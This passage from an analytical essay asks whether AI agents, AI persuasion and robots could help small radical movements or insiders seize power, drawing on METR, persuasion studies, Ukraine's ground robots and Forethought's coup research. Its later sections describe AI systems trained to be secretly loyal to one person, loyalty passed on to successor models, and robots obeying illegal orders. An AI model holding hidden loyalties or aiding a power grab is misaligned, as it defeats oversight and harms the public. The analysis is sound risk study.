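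The models did worse on tasks where a computer could not check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have made fast progress in coding and mathematics because a computer can mark the answers during training, which is much harder when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm.

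A movement often can't check its most important decisions in advance. Nobody in Petrograd could look up whether the garrison would stay in its barracks, and the Bolsheviks rose too early in July 1917 before getting the timing right in October. Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, which criticizes METR's AI benchmark, cites METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones. A computer can score every task, none involves other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource or penalize mistakes. A movement's work differs on all four points. Soldiers and police are trying to stop it, money and trusted people are short, and one mistake can send everyone to prison.

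Success rates inside AI companies are also lower than the benchmark suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. Success ranged from 79 percent for monitoring the training of models to 25 percent for writing the code that serves them to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts of AI far exceed what it does in practice, and calculates that agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six leading models real work from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for employees.

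If a plan has five steps that each depend on the one before, and an AI agent gets each step right 80 percent of the time with nobody checking in between, the whole plan works about one time in three. An experienced organizer could catch most of the errors. So AI in late 2026 seems more likely to let one organizer do the desk work of several than to replace the organizer, and it suits work in which a bad draft does no harm.

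In a few narrow jobs, AI has replaced nearly everyone. The founder of Griselda, a Ukrainian system for processing intercepted Russian communications, claims that it does 99 percent of the transcription work that people used to do (The Decoder, *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, 2026). He has a product to promote, but AI is known to be good at transcription.

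### Persuading soldiers

The evidence about AI is strongest for persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy proposal, exchanged messages with a person or an AI arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted about something nonpolitical.

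AI moved opinion by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for elite debaters (four of them world champions), 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for ordinary online workers. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, while 24 to 34 percent did after talking to a human persuader.

AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Limited to human speed and length, AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which partners had made things up.

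Conditions in a barracks are very different from those in the experiments. The participants had signed up for paid studies, and the conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes in the first experiment. A soldier under siege may have no time to read long messages, and his commander can take away his phone. Participants also risked nothing by agreeing with a policy. The nearest test of behavior asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children, and AI raised about 15 pence more per person than professional fundraisers did. That is weak evidence on whether AI could produce a mutiny, because a mutineer may be shot.

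The Taliban won surrenders in 2021 with short offers, which elders often delivered in person. Software could write such an offer, but it is worth accepting only if the people making it control the fighters.

### If opportunity is what movements lack

AI cadres could matter even if opportunity is the binding constraint. The argument that they would not is that a movement waiting for the state to fail gains nothing from extra members, human or not. The formula from the opening section, P = b × w1 + (1 − b) × w0, shows the error in that argument.

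The numbers in the table are invented for illustration. The chance of breakdown within a decade, b, is 5 percent, close to the rough estimate of 4 percent for an average country. The movement wins 10 percent of the time after a breakdown (w1) and 0.01 percent of the time against a working state (w0).

| Illustrative case | b | w1 | w0 | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 10% | 0.01% | 0.51% |
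| w0 doubles | 5% | 10% | 0.02% | 0.52% |
| w1 doubles | 5% | 20% | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| b doubles | 10% | 10% | 0.01% | 1.01% |

Doubling the movement's chance of winning against a working state adds almost nothing to its overall chance of taking power. Doubling its chance of winning after a breakdown nearly doubles the overall chance, about as much as doubling the chance of breakdown would, because almost all of the overall chance is the product of those two probabilities.

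A strict minimum rule would instead set P to the smaller of two chances, the one that opportunity alone would support and the one that capacity alone would support. If these are 0.5 percent and 1 percent, doubling capacity leaves P at 0.5 percent, while doubling opportunity raises it to 1 percent. People who conclude that AI cadres do not matter because opportunity is the limiting factor are assuming something like this rule.

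But the minimum rule gives that result only when applied to the decade as a whole. If it applies at each moment, the movement has no chance while the state works, because opportunity is zero. After a breakdown, capacity is the smaller quantity, and the movement wins with the 10 percent chance that its capacity gives it. The chance of a breakdown during the decade is 5 percent, so the movement's overall chance is 0.05 × 10 percent, or 0.5 percent, which is again the product of opportunity and capacity. On an ordinary day a movement would gain almost nothing from more members, but over the decade doubling its capacity would still about double its chance.

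The inference does hold under some conditions. In the example, the absolute gain is half a percentage point per decade, so among a hundred such countries, each with one such movement, the expected number of seizures per decade would rise from about 0.5 to 1. In a very secure country, b is so low that even a large increase in w1 would have a negligible effect. Greater capacity may also not raise w1 at all. If foreign armies would stop a movement after nine out of ten breakdowns, as Ethiopia stopped the Islamic Courts, the movement can win after at most one in ten, however capable it becomes.

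The result also depends on w0 being tiny. In this example, a given proportional gain in w0 matters more than the same gain in w1 once w0 exceeds about 0.5 percent. Outsiders have been far below that level, though a party with many officers inside the army might be close to it.

### Rivals with the same tools

Rivals can use AI too. Suppose five contenders are equally strong when the state fails, one of them is certain to win, and each one's chance equals its share of their combined capacity. Each then has a 20 percent chance. If one doubles its capacity, it holds two-sixths of the total, so its chance rises to 33 percent. If all five double their capacity, each one's chance is still 20 percent.

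| Contenders that double | Chance for each that doubles | Chance for each that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20% |
| One | 33% | 17% |
| Two | 29% | 14% |
| Three | 25% | 13% |
| Four | 22% | 11% |
| Five | 20% | – |

Early adopters gain at the expense of the rest, and late adopters mostly recover what they had lost. Every contender still has a reason to adopt, because its chance of taking power falls by almost half if it stays out while the other four double. With b at 5 percent, a movement that was the only one to double would raise its chance of taking power over the decade from 1 percent to about 1.7 percent.

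Defections could increase the advantage. Afghan soldiers gave up partly because they expected other soldiers to, and people who want to be on the winning side join whoever seems to be ahead. If five contenders started with equal capacity and each one's chance depended on the square of its capacity, one that doubled its capacity would raise its chance from 20 to 50 percent. But a small movement would probably start weaker than its rivals. If chances were instead proportional to capacity, a movement facing one general with ten times its capacity would have a 9 percent chance of winning. Doubling only the movement's capacity would raise that to 17 percent, and doubling only the general's would lower it to 5 percent.

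It matters who adopts AI first. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that power could go to whoever can most easily get and use the best systems, probably governments, large companies and well-funded campaigns. It could also go to the companies that build the systems, since they can decide which positions their models will argue for. But the researchers also consider that cheap persuasion could instead help small groups compete with richer rivals.

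Rival groups with equal access to AI may not use it equally. *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) argued that Republicans in the United States were adopting AI faster than their opponents and might gain a systematic advantage from it. Both parties are legal and operate in a rich country, whereas a banned movement has a harder time getting access because companies can refuse to serve it. This would matter less if the movement could run a good enough model without those companies.

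Money is another limit. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October. A hundred organizers working that way would cost about $88 million a year, more than most small movements could afford. Conversations use far less computing than agents that write software all day, so a poor movement would probably use AI for propaganda well before planning.

Drones, the nearest precedent in the recent cases, favored the rebels in Syria and the army in Mali. A small movement can therefore be first to use a new technology, but it cannot count on an early lead. If a general or the old ruling party adopted AI first, a radical movement's chance of winning could fall even though the movement was no weaker.

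### How long the opening lasts

A lead matters more when rivals have no time to catch up. The time between the state's breakdown and the seizure of power was about four months in Afghanistan in 2021, five in Cuba and eight in Russia. In Iran the monarchy fell about two months after the first serious mutinies, and in Syria the government fell twelve days after the offensive began.

Recruitment can be too slow for such openings. The Bolsheviks grew about tenfold in eight months, doubling roughly every ten weeks. At that pace a movement would grow by about 12 percent in twelve days and not quite double in two months. It would have to face a short crisis largely with the people it already had, as HTS did in Damascus.

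The Taliban recruited far faster in 1994, but they drew on existing religious schools, and a movement without a similar source of recruits can't expect to grow that fast.

AI could partly fill the gap because a movement does not have to train each additional agent. A party that used one agent to answer letters could use a hundred the next day if it had the money and computing power. This would help most with work that increases suddenly when a government falls, such as answering questions from the public, translating, and sorting the old state's files. The movement would then be short of people to direct the agents. OpenAI's figures come from a company full of specialists, and people remain central to the work there.

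The effect of AI persuasion may also last long enough to matter during a brief chance to seize power. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again 5 to 10 months later and found that AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. AI's effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. More would presumably remain after two or three weeks, perhaps enough to influence whether a soldier goes home or stays at his post. But a movement that has to fight a civil war afterwards, as the Bolsheviks did, needs members whose commitment lasts for years.

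Software is also hard to run while a state is breaking down. Electricity failed during the crises in Iran, Berlin and Bamako. The online forum essay *on selectorate theory and the narrowing window* argues that AI depends on centralized and vulnerable infrastructure. Even if the data center is safely abroad, people in a city under siege need working phones and masts to reach it. If these failed, a movement that had replaced its couriers with AI could lose much of its workforce just as the government was losing its army.

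AI gives a movement less of an advantage when the opening is long. Over four or five years, as in Afghanistan before 1996 or in Cambodia, a movement can train people, and its rivals can buy the same systems. In the rivalry calculation, a short opening may leave one adopter with 33 percent, while a long one gives the others time to push it back towards 20.

### People who hold ground

One objection to the idea of AI cadres is that movements lacked armed people who would stay at a post under fire, and rarely lacked office workers. Sihanouk and Banisadr had many supporters but were short of fighters like these.

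AI could release some members for armed work, but not many. Suppose a movement has 6,000 members, a fifth of whom do desk work, and AI takes over all of it. The number available to fight rises 25 percent, from 4,800 to 6,000. It would double only if half the members had been doing desk work. JNIM's shortage of fighters in Mali is far too large for AI to make up this way. This calculation excludes work the movement never had people to do, such as talking to thousands of soldiers individually, which might matter more than the jobs AI takes over.

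Machines might reduce the number of armed people needed, and the best evidence on this comes from the war in Ukraine. *Robots don't bleed* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) reports a Ukrainian commander's claim that in the summer of 2025 his unit took a Russian position and captured soldiers using only ground robots and drones. The claim is hard to verify. Ukrainian officers also say that a single robot with a machine gun held off a Russian advance for 45 days, with its crew servicing it every two days. By August 2026, Ukraine's ground robots were carrying out more than 25,000 missions a month, including supply runs and evacuation of the wounded, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*.

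People still controlled these machines. The Decoder reports that a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research organization, found no system on the Ukrainian battlefield that could find, select and attack targets by itself. But AI made each operator more effective. Software that steers a drone over the last stretch to its target raised the hit rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so one or two drones could do what had taken eight or nine, and pilots needed less skill. Both a small armed movement and the army it was fighting could gain from this kind of improvement.

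Robots are still weak at holding ground. Robert Tollast, a land warfare analyst at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told CNN that ground robots would probably struggle to hold territory, and compared them to tanks without infantry. Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*, agrees that drones can't replace foot soldiers. The Cipher Brief's *How Ukraine's Ground Robots Are Changing the Battlefield* (2026) describes an operation in which robots broke into Russian lines and cleared the way for infantry. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, reports that Russian drones defeated that assault. Axe thinks the next attempt might succeed because Ukraine is building such robots by the tens of thousands, but few small movements could build even a thousand.

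A force occupying a capital also has to search houses, guard the treasury, arrest ministers without starting a riot, and judge whether an angry crowd is dangerous. These tasks have little in common with trench warfare, and robots armed with machine guns are poorly suited to them.

The objection is weaker when the armed people come from the old state. The winners in Russia, Afghanistan and Yemen got men whom somebody else had armed to join them, or at least not to fight them. That depended on information, promises and persuasion. AI can help with information and persuasion, but it is harder for it to help with promises or with keeping the new men loyal. More persuasive messages would not have saved the Taliban's 1997 deal with a general in Mazar-i-Sharif, because it bound nobody else in the city.

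### Does AI shrink the coalition a ruler needs?

The arithmetic so far assumes that AI helps a movement that still needs people. A bolder argument is that advanced AI removes most of that need. It draws on selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). In this theory, a ruler depends on a winning coalition, the supporters he needs to stay in power. If the coalition is small, he can keep its members loyal with private rewards and neglect everyone else.

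*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that military and government leaders could stage a coup without human supporters if they replaced their personnel with AI systems loyal only to them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also relates AI to the coalition that a regime needs to run the state and prevent uprisings. In 2026 Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, extended the argument to cases without a coup. As Qureshi summarizes her view, elections, laws and the threat of strikes could remain but no longer restrain an elite that doesn't need people to carry out even its largest projects.

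The historical cases support part of this reasoning. Rulers and would-be rulers, such as the shah and Kapp, often fell because people they needed stopped working or obeying. A ruler who did not need people to run railways and oil fields or to serve as guards could not be brought down this way.

But the argument depends on AI doing nearly all the work that people could withhold. If AI did nine tenths of the jobs on a railway, the workers in the remaining tenth could still stop the trains, and they might have more bargaining power than before because there would be fewer of them to replace. Oil wells, power lines and barracks needed people in 2026. Forethought's scenario assumes systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategic planning, and the models that did poorly on METR's judgment tests were not at that level.

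AI might shrink the coalition needed to govern before it shrinks the one needed to seize power. Small movements that won were short of administrators, so the Taliban kept most of the lower-ranking officials in 2021 and the Khmer Rouge abolished much of what officials did. AI could eventually let a small group keep the payroll, the tax office and the courts' paperwork going without the old officials' cooperation, so those officials could not obstruct it the way Kapp's officials obstructed him. This would raise w1 in the formula, because a seizure counts only if it lasts a year.

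It is still doubtful that replacing cadres with AI would help outsiders. Forethought thinks heads of state, military officials and the leaders of companies that build the most advanced AI are the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. They all already control soldiers or AI systems. A radical movement outside the government would first have to capture or buy such systems, and if the government had already replaced many of its soldiers with machines, the movement would have fewer soldiers to win over.

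A movement that replaces people with AI can also become dependent on its suppliers. If it governed with a few hundred members and an AI system run by a foreign company, it would be in much the same position as the Afghan air force, which relied on foreign mechanics. It would have fewer people to keep loyal, but the company could cut it off, a foreign government could order the company to do so, and rivals could attack the power supply or the network. Forethought warns that AI systems could have hidden loyalties to whoever built them, and a movement that did not build its own systems would have trouble ruling this out.

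## Whether AI can cause or prevent state breakdown

The calculation about AI cadres used a fixed 5 percent chance of state breakdown (b) in a decade, but AI could also raise or lower that chance. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) build on the work of the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who place free societies in a narrow corridor between a state that overpowers its people and one too weak to protect them. Human-level AI might push a country out of the corridor into a "despotic Leviathan", which watches and controls everyone, or an "absent Leviathan", which loses its authority to private groups with powerful AI of their own. (Leviathan was Thomas Hobbes's name for the state.) Radical movements would have little chance of taking power under a despotic state, but perhaps a good chance under an absent one.

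### Soldiers who can't desert

In most of the takeovers described so far, the government fell when its soldiers deserted, surrendered or stood aside. Most of the Petrograd garrison stayed in barracks, the shah's commanders declared neutrality, and Afghan outposts accepted the Taliban's terms. Chorley and Russell both concluded that rebels cannot expect to beat an army that stays loyal. A government that replaced its soldiers with machines might therefore be very hard to overthrow.

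*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes this argument as part of a larger one, that people could lose influence over governments and economies step by step as those institutions stop needing them. Today a state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army and police, so it has to keep enough of them content. A government can't abuse its soldiers and police, or the communities they come from, beyond a certain point, because they could overthrow it or let somebody else do so. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders, individually or as whole units.

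Machines have no relatives in the crowd, and they carry out any order they aren't designed to reject. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to improve surveillance too, so that a government could break up a protest before it grew large enough to matter. In Iran, people joined the marches once they expected many others to join. They might never have expected this if the police had found the first few hundred organizers in time.

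A government with an automated force could stop worrying about desertion only if the machines could do a soldier's whole job, which in a capital is mostly guarding, searching and facing crowds, and if the people who operate and repair them stayed loyal. In an invented example, a government replaces 100,000 soldiers with machines that need 3,000 operators and mechanics. For the same wage bill, it could pay each of them 33 times as much, and it could watch them more closely. But if 300 of them walked out, a tenth of the force would stop working, whereas 300 deserters would be only 0.3 percent of the original army. A conspirator would also have far fewer people to win over.

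The government would need a secure supply of parts, software and electricity too. Half of Afghanistan's working Black Hawks stopped flying within three months of the foreign mechanics leaving. A poor country that bought automated police abroad would no longer rely on men who might desert, but it would rely on a foreign supplier that might leave. The loss of a foreign supplier brought down governments in Kabul in both 1992 and 2021. The government would also have to secure the machines against hackers, their manufacturer and ambitious generals.

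Even a force that met all these conditions would not have saved every government. It would have helped most where soldiers refused to act against crowds, as in Petrograd in February 1917 and Tehran in December 1978. But oil workers in Iran could still have cut off the shah's revenue. Around Phnom Penh in 1975, many soldiers fought until they had no ammunition left, and machines would have run out of ammunition too.

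No government had a force like this in late 2026. Ukraine had probably gone further than any other state in replacing soldiers with ground robots, because it was short of infantry. *Ukraine Ground Robots Build Operational Endurance as Mission Count Surges* (News Anyway, 2026) reports that Ukraine ordered 25,000 of them in the first half of 2026, twice as many as in all of 2025. The growth has surprised even enthusiasts. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, predicted in 2018 that ground forces would use tens of thousands of robots by mid-century. His *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* (2026) describes the war in Ukraine as the first generation of robotic ground combat.

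Most of these robots carry things. Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026) reports that their monthly supply runs and evacuations more than tripled between January and August. Mint's *Unmanned frontline* relays a Reuters report that one Ukrainian corps aimed to replace about a third of its front-line troops with unmanned systems by the end of the year. Reuters thought infantry would remain essential because the robots have limited mobility and factories can't build enough of them. A robot company commander told reporters that people still had to provide "judgment, control, and responsibility". All of this experience comes from fighting a foreign army, so it is a poor guide to how machines would handle a crowd of the government's own citizens.

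Supply robots could strengthen a weak government sooner than armed robots could, because Afghan garrisons surrendered partly from hunger and thirst. The Varkhan, a Ukrainian model, can carry 300 kilograms for up to 37 kilometers. If a soldier needs roughly five kilograms of food and water a day, one trip would supply an outpost of 30 men for two days. The Taliban could have mined the road or shot the robot, but the government would have lost a machine instead of a truck and its crew. However, Afghanistan couldn't maintain its helicopters, and many of the governments most at risk of breakdown would have similar trouble maintaining robots.

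States have made more progress with surveillance. In *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), the economist Samuel Hammond writes that China's leaders studied the 2011 uprisings in Tunisia and Egypt and then invested much more in monitoring the internet. Their 2023 draft rules for AI chatbots banned content that advocates overthrowing the socialist system. Nobody can say how much this lowered China's chance of breakdown, since its army was loyal both before and after the new controls.

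### Ways AI might break a state

Hammond is better known for the opposite concern, that AI will weaken governments. He assumes that widespread access to powerful AI will be at least as destabilizing as the printing press, which he thinks led to civil wars and uprisings before it helped create the modern nation-state. In the first part of the Foundation for American Innovation series, he attributes the English Civil War of the 1640s to disruptive technological change, though he acknowledges that its immediate causes were complex.

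Hammond's mechanism comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who explained why firms do some work themselves and buy the rest. Governments similarly do certain jobs because private people would find it too expensive to bargain, check on each other and enforce agreements. Hammond expects AI to change these costs greatly, and private companies to adopt it much faster than governments, which have to follow constitutions and procedures. Liberal governments would then become weaker relative to everyone else.

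In a later part of the Foundation for American Innovation series, he turns this into a timeline, which he calls informed speculation. In it, AI-written lawsuits overwhelm the courts in the early 2030s, and regulators can no longer keep track of the economy. By the 2040s the United States is "a failed state but for its archipelago of micro-jurisdictions", its army concentrates on internal threats, and communism and a new kind of fascism have revived. These conditions would give a small radical movement a very good opportunity to seize power.

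The English Civil War is weak evidence for this forecast. Goldstone found breakdowns in the Ottoman Empire and China at about the same time, although the Chinese had been printing for many centuries and the Ottoman Turks printed almost nothing in their own language before the 1720s. Goldstone's explanation, population growth, fits all three cases better. Hammond himself also cites contrary evidence, a study by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso. It found that as railroads and telegraph lines spread across the United States in the nineteenth century, politicians could monitor distant officials more easily, and the federal bureaucracy grew.

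The historical cases suggest a way to judge his specific mechanisms. States broke down mainly after they lost wars, failed to pay their armies or lost the support of their patrons, and each of these hurt the army directly.

Hammond expects tax revenue to fall as income shifts from labor to capital and AI accountants make everyone's taxes harder to audit. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which states fund themselves by taxing AI profits and no longer depend on what their citizens earn. Both could be right about different countries. A government with large AI companies on its territory could tax their profits, while others might lose wage taxes as foreign software replaces workers, without gaining other revenue in return.

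Sudden losses of money have helped to break states. Najibullah's government fell within four months of losing Soviet aid. But a tax base that shrinks over ten years gives a government time to raise other taxes, or to cut schools before it cuts soldiers' pay. In 1923 Germany's currency was almost worthless, yet the army still obeyed the government. Adding debt and inflation did not improve the forecasts that Goldstone and his colleagues made for the CIA-funded task force. By late 2026 there was no known case of AI leaving a government unable to pay its army.

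A state that grew rich on AI profits could be fragile in another way. Kulveit and colleagues compare it with rentier states funded by oil. The shah's Iran was one, and strikers and conscripts brought it down despite its oil income. They could also bring down a government that lived on AI profits, until it had automated its guards and power stations too.

**Lost jobs.** The evidence here is better, though indirect. Forethought expects AI to cause turmoil through job losses and sharper international rivalry, and cites research linking such turmoil to coups and to the gradual removal of checks on elected leaders. Goldstone's stress index would also rise if AI pushed down wages relative to output and left many graduates competing for few professional jobs.

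The Great Depression is the closest precedent in rich countries for mass unemployment. At its worst, about a quarter of American workers and close to a third of German workers had no job, but both armies kept obeying their governments. Germany's radicals came to power by winning votes and making a bargain with conservatives, and the president legally appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor in January 1933. Hitler's party was not a small movement by then, with about 850,000 members, more than eight for every soldier. Mass unemployment may help a large radical party in a working state more than a small group waiting for the state to break down.

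**Attacks on computer systems.** An attack on a payroll system could in principle leave soldiers unpaid, as corrupt officers did in Cambodia and Afghanistan. In April 2022 a criminal group called Conti broke into the computers of Costa Rica's finance ministry, and the new president declared a national emergency in May. Tax and customs systems were down for weeks, and many teachers were paid late or not at all, but the government kept working and the police kept obeying it. This is an incomplete test because Costa Rica has no army. On the morning of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems, some of which the Ukrainian military used, but the army fought on.

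Governments usually repair hacked systems within weeks or months, whereas Afghan soldiers had gone unpaid for months before they gave up. A cyberattack would be more dangerous during a crisis. Taliban fighters told policemen through loudspeakers that their commanders had surrendered. An attacker who controlled an army's messaging system could tell every garrison the same thing at once, imitating its general's voice. That might make an army that already doubted its chances give up, but it would probably only confuse a sound one.

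**Governments too slow to keep up.** Hammond's favorite example is New York's taxi trade. Within five years of ride-hailing apps arriving, taxis fell from about 90 percent of trips to about 10 percent, and private platforms replaced a public commission as the trade's effective regulator. The city kept its police throughout. A government can lose control of many markets, and lose most of its inspectors, while it still pays, commands and relies on its soldiers. Hammond's forecast comes closer to state breakdown where he predicts that neighborhoods will buy their own drones and cities will become companies that provide their own security. Private armies did divide up Libya, but only after the state had failed, so Libya doesn't show that private power can cause a state to fail.

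None of these four mechanisms had broken a state by 2026. AI might do more through war, the oldest cause of state breakdown. Hammond imagines strong states using AI to conquer their failed neighbors. A government whose enemy automated first could also lose its army as quickly as the tsar lost his regulars. But defeat has only occasionally led to revolution, which followed one of the eight Latin American defeats that Geddes counted.

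### A coup against a working state

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a few people might be able to seize power without a state breakdown. In the formula's terms, AI could raise w0, the chance of winning against a working state. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but the plotters needed soldiers to cooperate, and soldiers in established democracies almost never do.

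Coup plotters have seldom needed most of the army. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson uses Naunihal Singh's book on military coups, *Seizing Power*, to explain how someone with a third of the troops could beat someone with two thirds. Singh thinks soldiers want above all to avoid fighting each other, so they join the side they expect to win. A plotter takes the radio station and a few important buildings and announces that the generals support him. If no unit dares to object first, the generals end up supporting him. Davidson thinks a tenth of the forces could be enough, even if most of the others would have preferred the old government. In 2021, Afghan garrisons reasoned in much the same way about which side would win.

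Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways AI could make it easier for a small group to seize power. The most direct is an automated force that obeys one person. In one scenario, a president facing a foreign threat insists that new military robots follow his orders as commander in chief. The developers train the robots to obey both him and the law without specifying which takes priority, and some of the robots later carry out illegal orders.

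The head of an AI company could replace employees with AI systems that obey only him, and tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would pass this loyalty on to the next, including the systems the army eventually bought. A few people could also keep the best systems for planning, hacking and weapons design to themselves, and use them to hack the army's robots or secretly build their own.

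Davidson adds that if a tenth of the military's machines were secretly loyal to the plotter, the plot could succeed as long as the rest did nothing, like most of the Petrograd garrison in October 1917. A rule that military robots must stay out of constitutional crises would guarantee that inaction, even though it sounds like a safeguard.

### Why access favors insiders

Forethought considers heads of state, military officials and AI project leaders the most likely plotters, and all of them already have authority over AI systems or access to them. A president can demand loyal systems on grounds of national security, and a general commands the units that receive them. A company's executives decide how it trains its models and can use them months before the public can. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the strongest future systems to appear first inside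 the companies that build them, and think that some may never be released.

An outside movement would get the public version, later and with safeguards that make it refuse many requests, and the government would have at least the same version. Davidson similarly worries more about AI-enabled coups than AI-assisted biological terrorism, because plenty of people who want power will control advanced AI anyway, whereas terrorists would have to get hold of it first.

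A radical movement could get around this only with help from inside or by hacking the military's machines, which would require much better tools than the defenders have. The movements that overthrew working states in Kabul in 1978 and Baghdad in 1968 had help from army officers who were members or sympathizers. Forethought mentions that a senior employee or a foreign government could also plant hidden loyalties in an AI system. One supporter at an AI company might then help a movement more than thousands of cadres, if that person could work on the training itself and colleagues didn't notice.

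Arms companies have long had powerful weapons but have not used them to take over the countries they supply. Davidson explains that soldiers loyal to the law operate the weapons, and that several competing suppliers would have to conspire to seize power. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for those soldiers, and an AI company far ahead of its rivals could become the only supplier that mattered. A private force with its own men has already tried something similar. In June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin, head of the Wagner Group, sent a column of mercenaries towards Moscow. Most regular troops neither joined nor stopped him, and he turned back within a day.

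### Objections to the coup argument

Davidson and his colleagues say that all of this requires AI "much more advanced" than the systems available when they published in April 2025. AI had improved a great deal by late 2026, but Ukraine's robots still needed operators, and the best models still did badly at work that a computer can't check. Davidson told Filan that he expected AI to become good at political strategy later than at coding or mathematics, because nobody can quickly tell a model whether its plan was any good. He was more impressed by the evidence on persuasion.

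The authors reply that these capabilities could arrive quickly, that good rules against misusing them are hard to design, and that safeguards must be in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup. This is a good reason to start early, but it isn't evidence that the capabilities will arrive. Their dates come from researchers and company leaders who thought it plausible that AI would surpass human experts within five or ten years. A state without an automated army doesn't yet face a risk from disloyal robots, so the argument currently concerns what might happen later in a small number of rich countries.

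Another objection is that other people would also have AI and could use it to stop the plotter. Forethought accepts that a small group would find it hard to take over if everyone had the same systems. Its argument therefore depends on one project pulling far ahead, or on a few people inside a project shutting out the rest. It expects rising costs, AI that speeds up AI research, and government takeovers of the industry to have this effect. Forethought reports that only three companies had ever led GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, by April 2025, so few companies were at the front, but they were still competing.

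Armies are also cautious buyers. Davidson and his colleagues answer that war or the fear of it makes armies hurry, so they propose that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, divide control so that no one person commands enough machines for a coup, and have the machines refuse illegal orders. This last proposal would restore the restraint that Kulveit and colleagues fear losing, but through software instead of soldiers' consciences. The designers would have to decide in advance what a machine does when two people both claim to be the lawful government. Petrograd's regiments faced that question in 1917, and each settled it by debate.

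People who seize power in a coup also have to keep it. In Davidson's example from Ghana, officers took power but eventually handed it back because of widespread discontent. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people who stopped cooperating, but that would require machines able to run most of an economy, which are even further off than machines able to occupy a few buildings.

### Fanatics without a state

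The people best placed to carry out an AI-enabled coup need not be radicals, but David Althaus and his co-authors worry about what would happen if they were. They define ideological fanaticism as absolute certainty combined with a division of humanity into good and evil and a willingness to use any amount of violence. By their count, fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten deadliest mass killings since 1800.

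They also argue that fanatics are unusually good at seizing power by force because they are devoted, united and unscrupulous, and they cite Lenin, Mao and the Iranian revolution. Choosing only winners as examples is the mistake that Geddes warned about. The communists who attacked barracks in Tallinn and police stations in Hamburg were probably just as devoted, but the state defeated them in hours or days. Althaus and his co-authors also argue that fanatics usually lose in the long run, because they make enemies of possible allies and ignore evidence that contradicts their beliefs. The three governments that the authors consider clearly fanatical, in Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, rule about 2 percent of the world's people.

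Their most original claim is that technology could let people do large-scale harm without controlling a state. The Khmer Rouge had perhaps a thousand guerrillas in 1969 and could kill only on a small scale. They caused well over a million deaths only after they controlled Cambodia's territory and food. Althaus and his co-authors think that one fanatic with a superintelligent AI that followed his wishes might do enormous damage without governing anything. Preventing state breakdown would then protect people much less than it has so far.

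The claim depends on AI systems that did not exist in 2026 and that a fanatic would have difficulty getting access to. Even a fanatic who controlled such a system would need chips and electricity, and the data center would be on some government's territory. As long as its police obeyed, that government could send them in to cut the power. The fanatic would be safe from them only if the system could defend itself, copies were running in many countries, or the state around the data center had already broken down.
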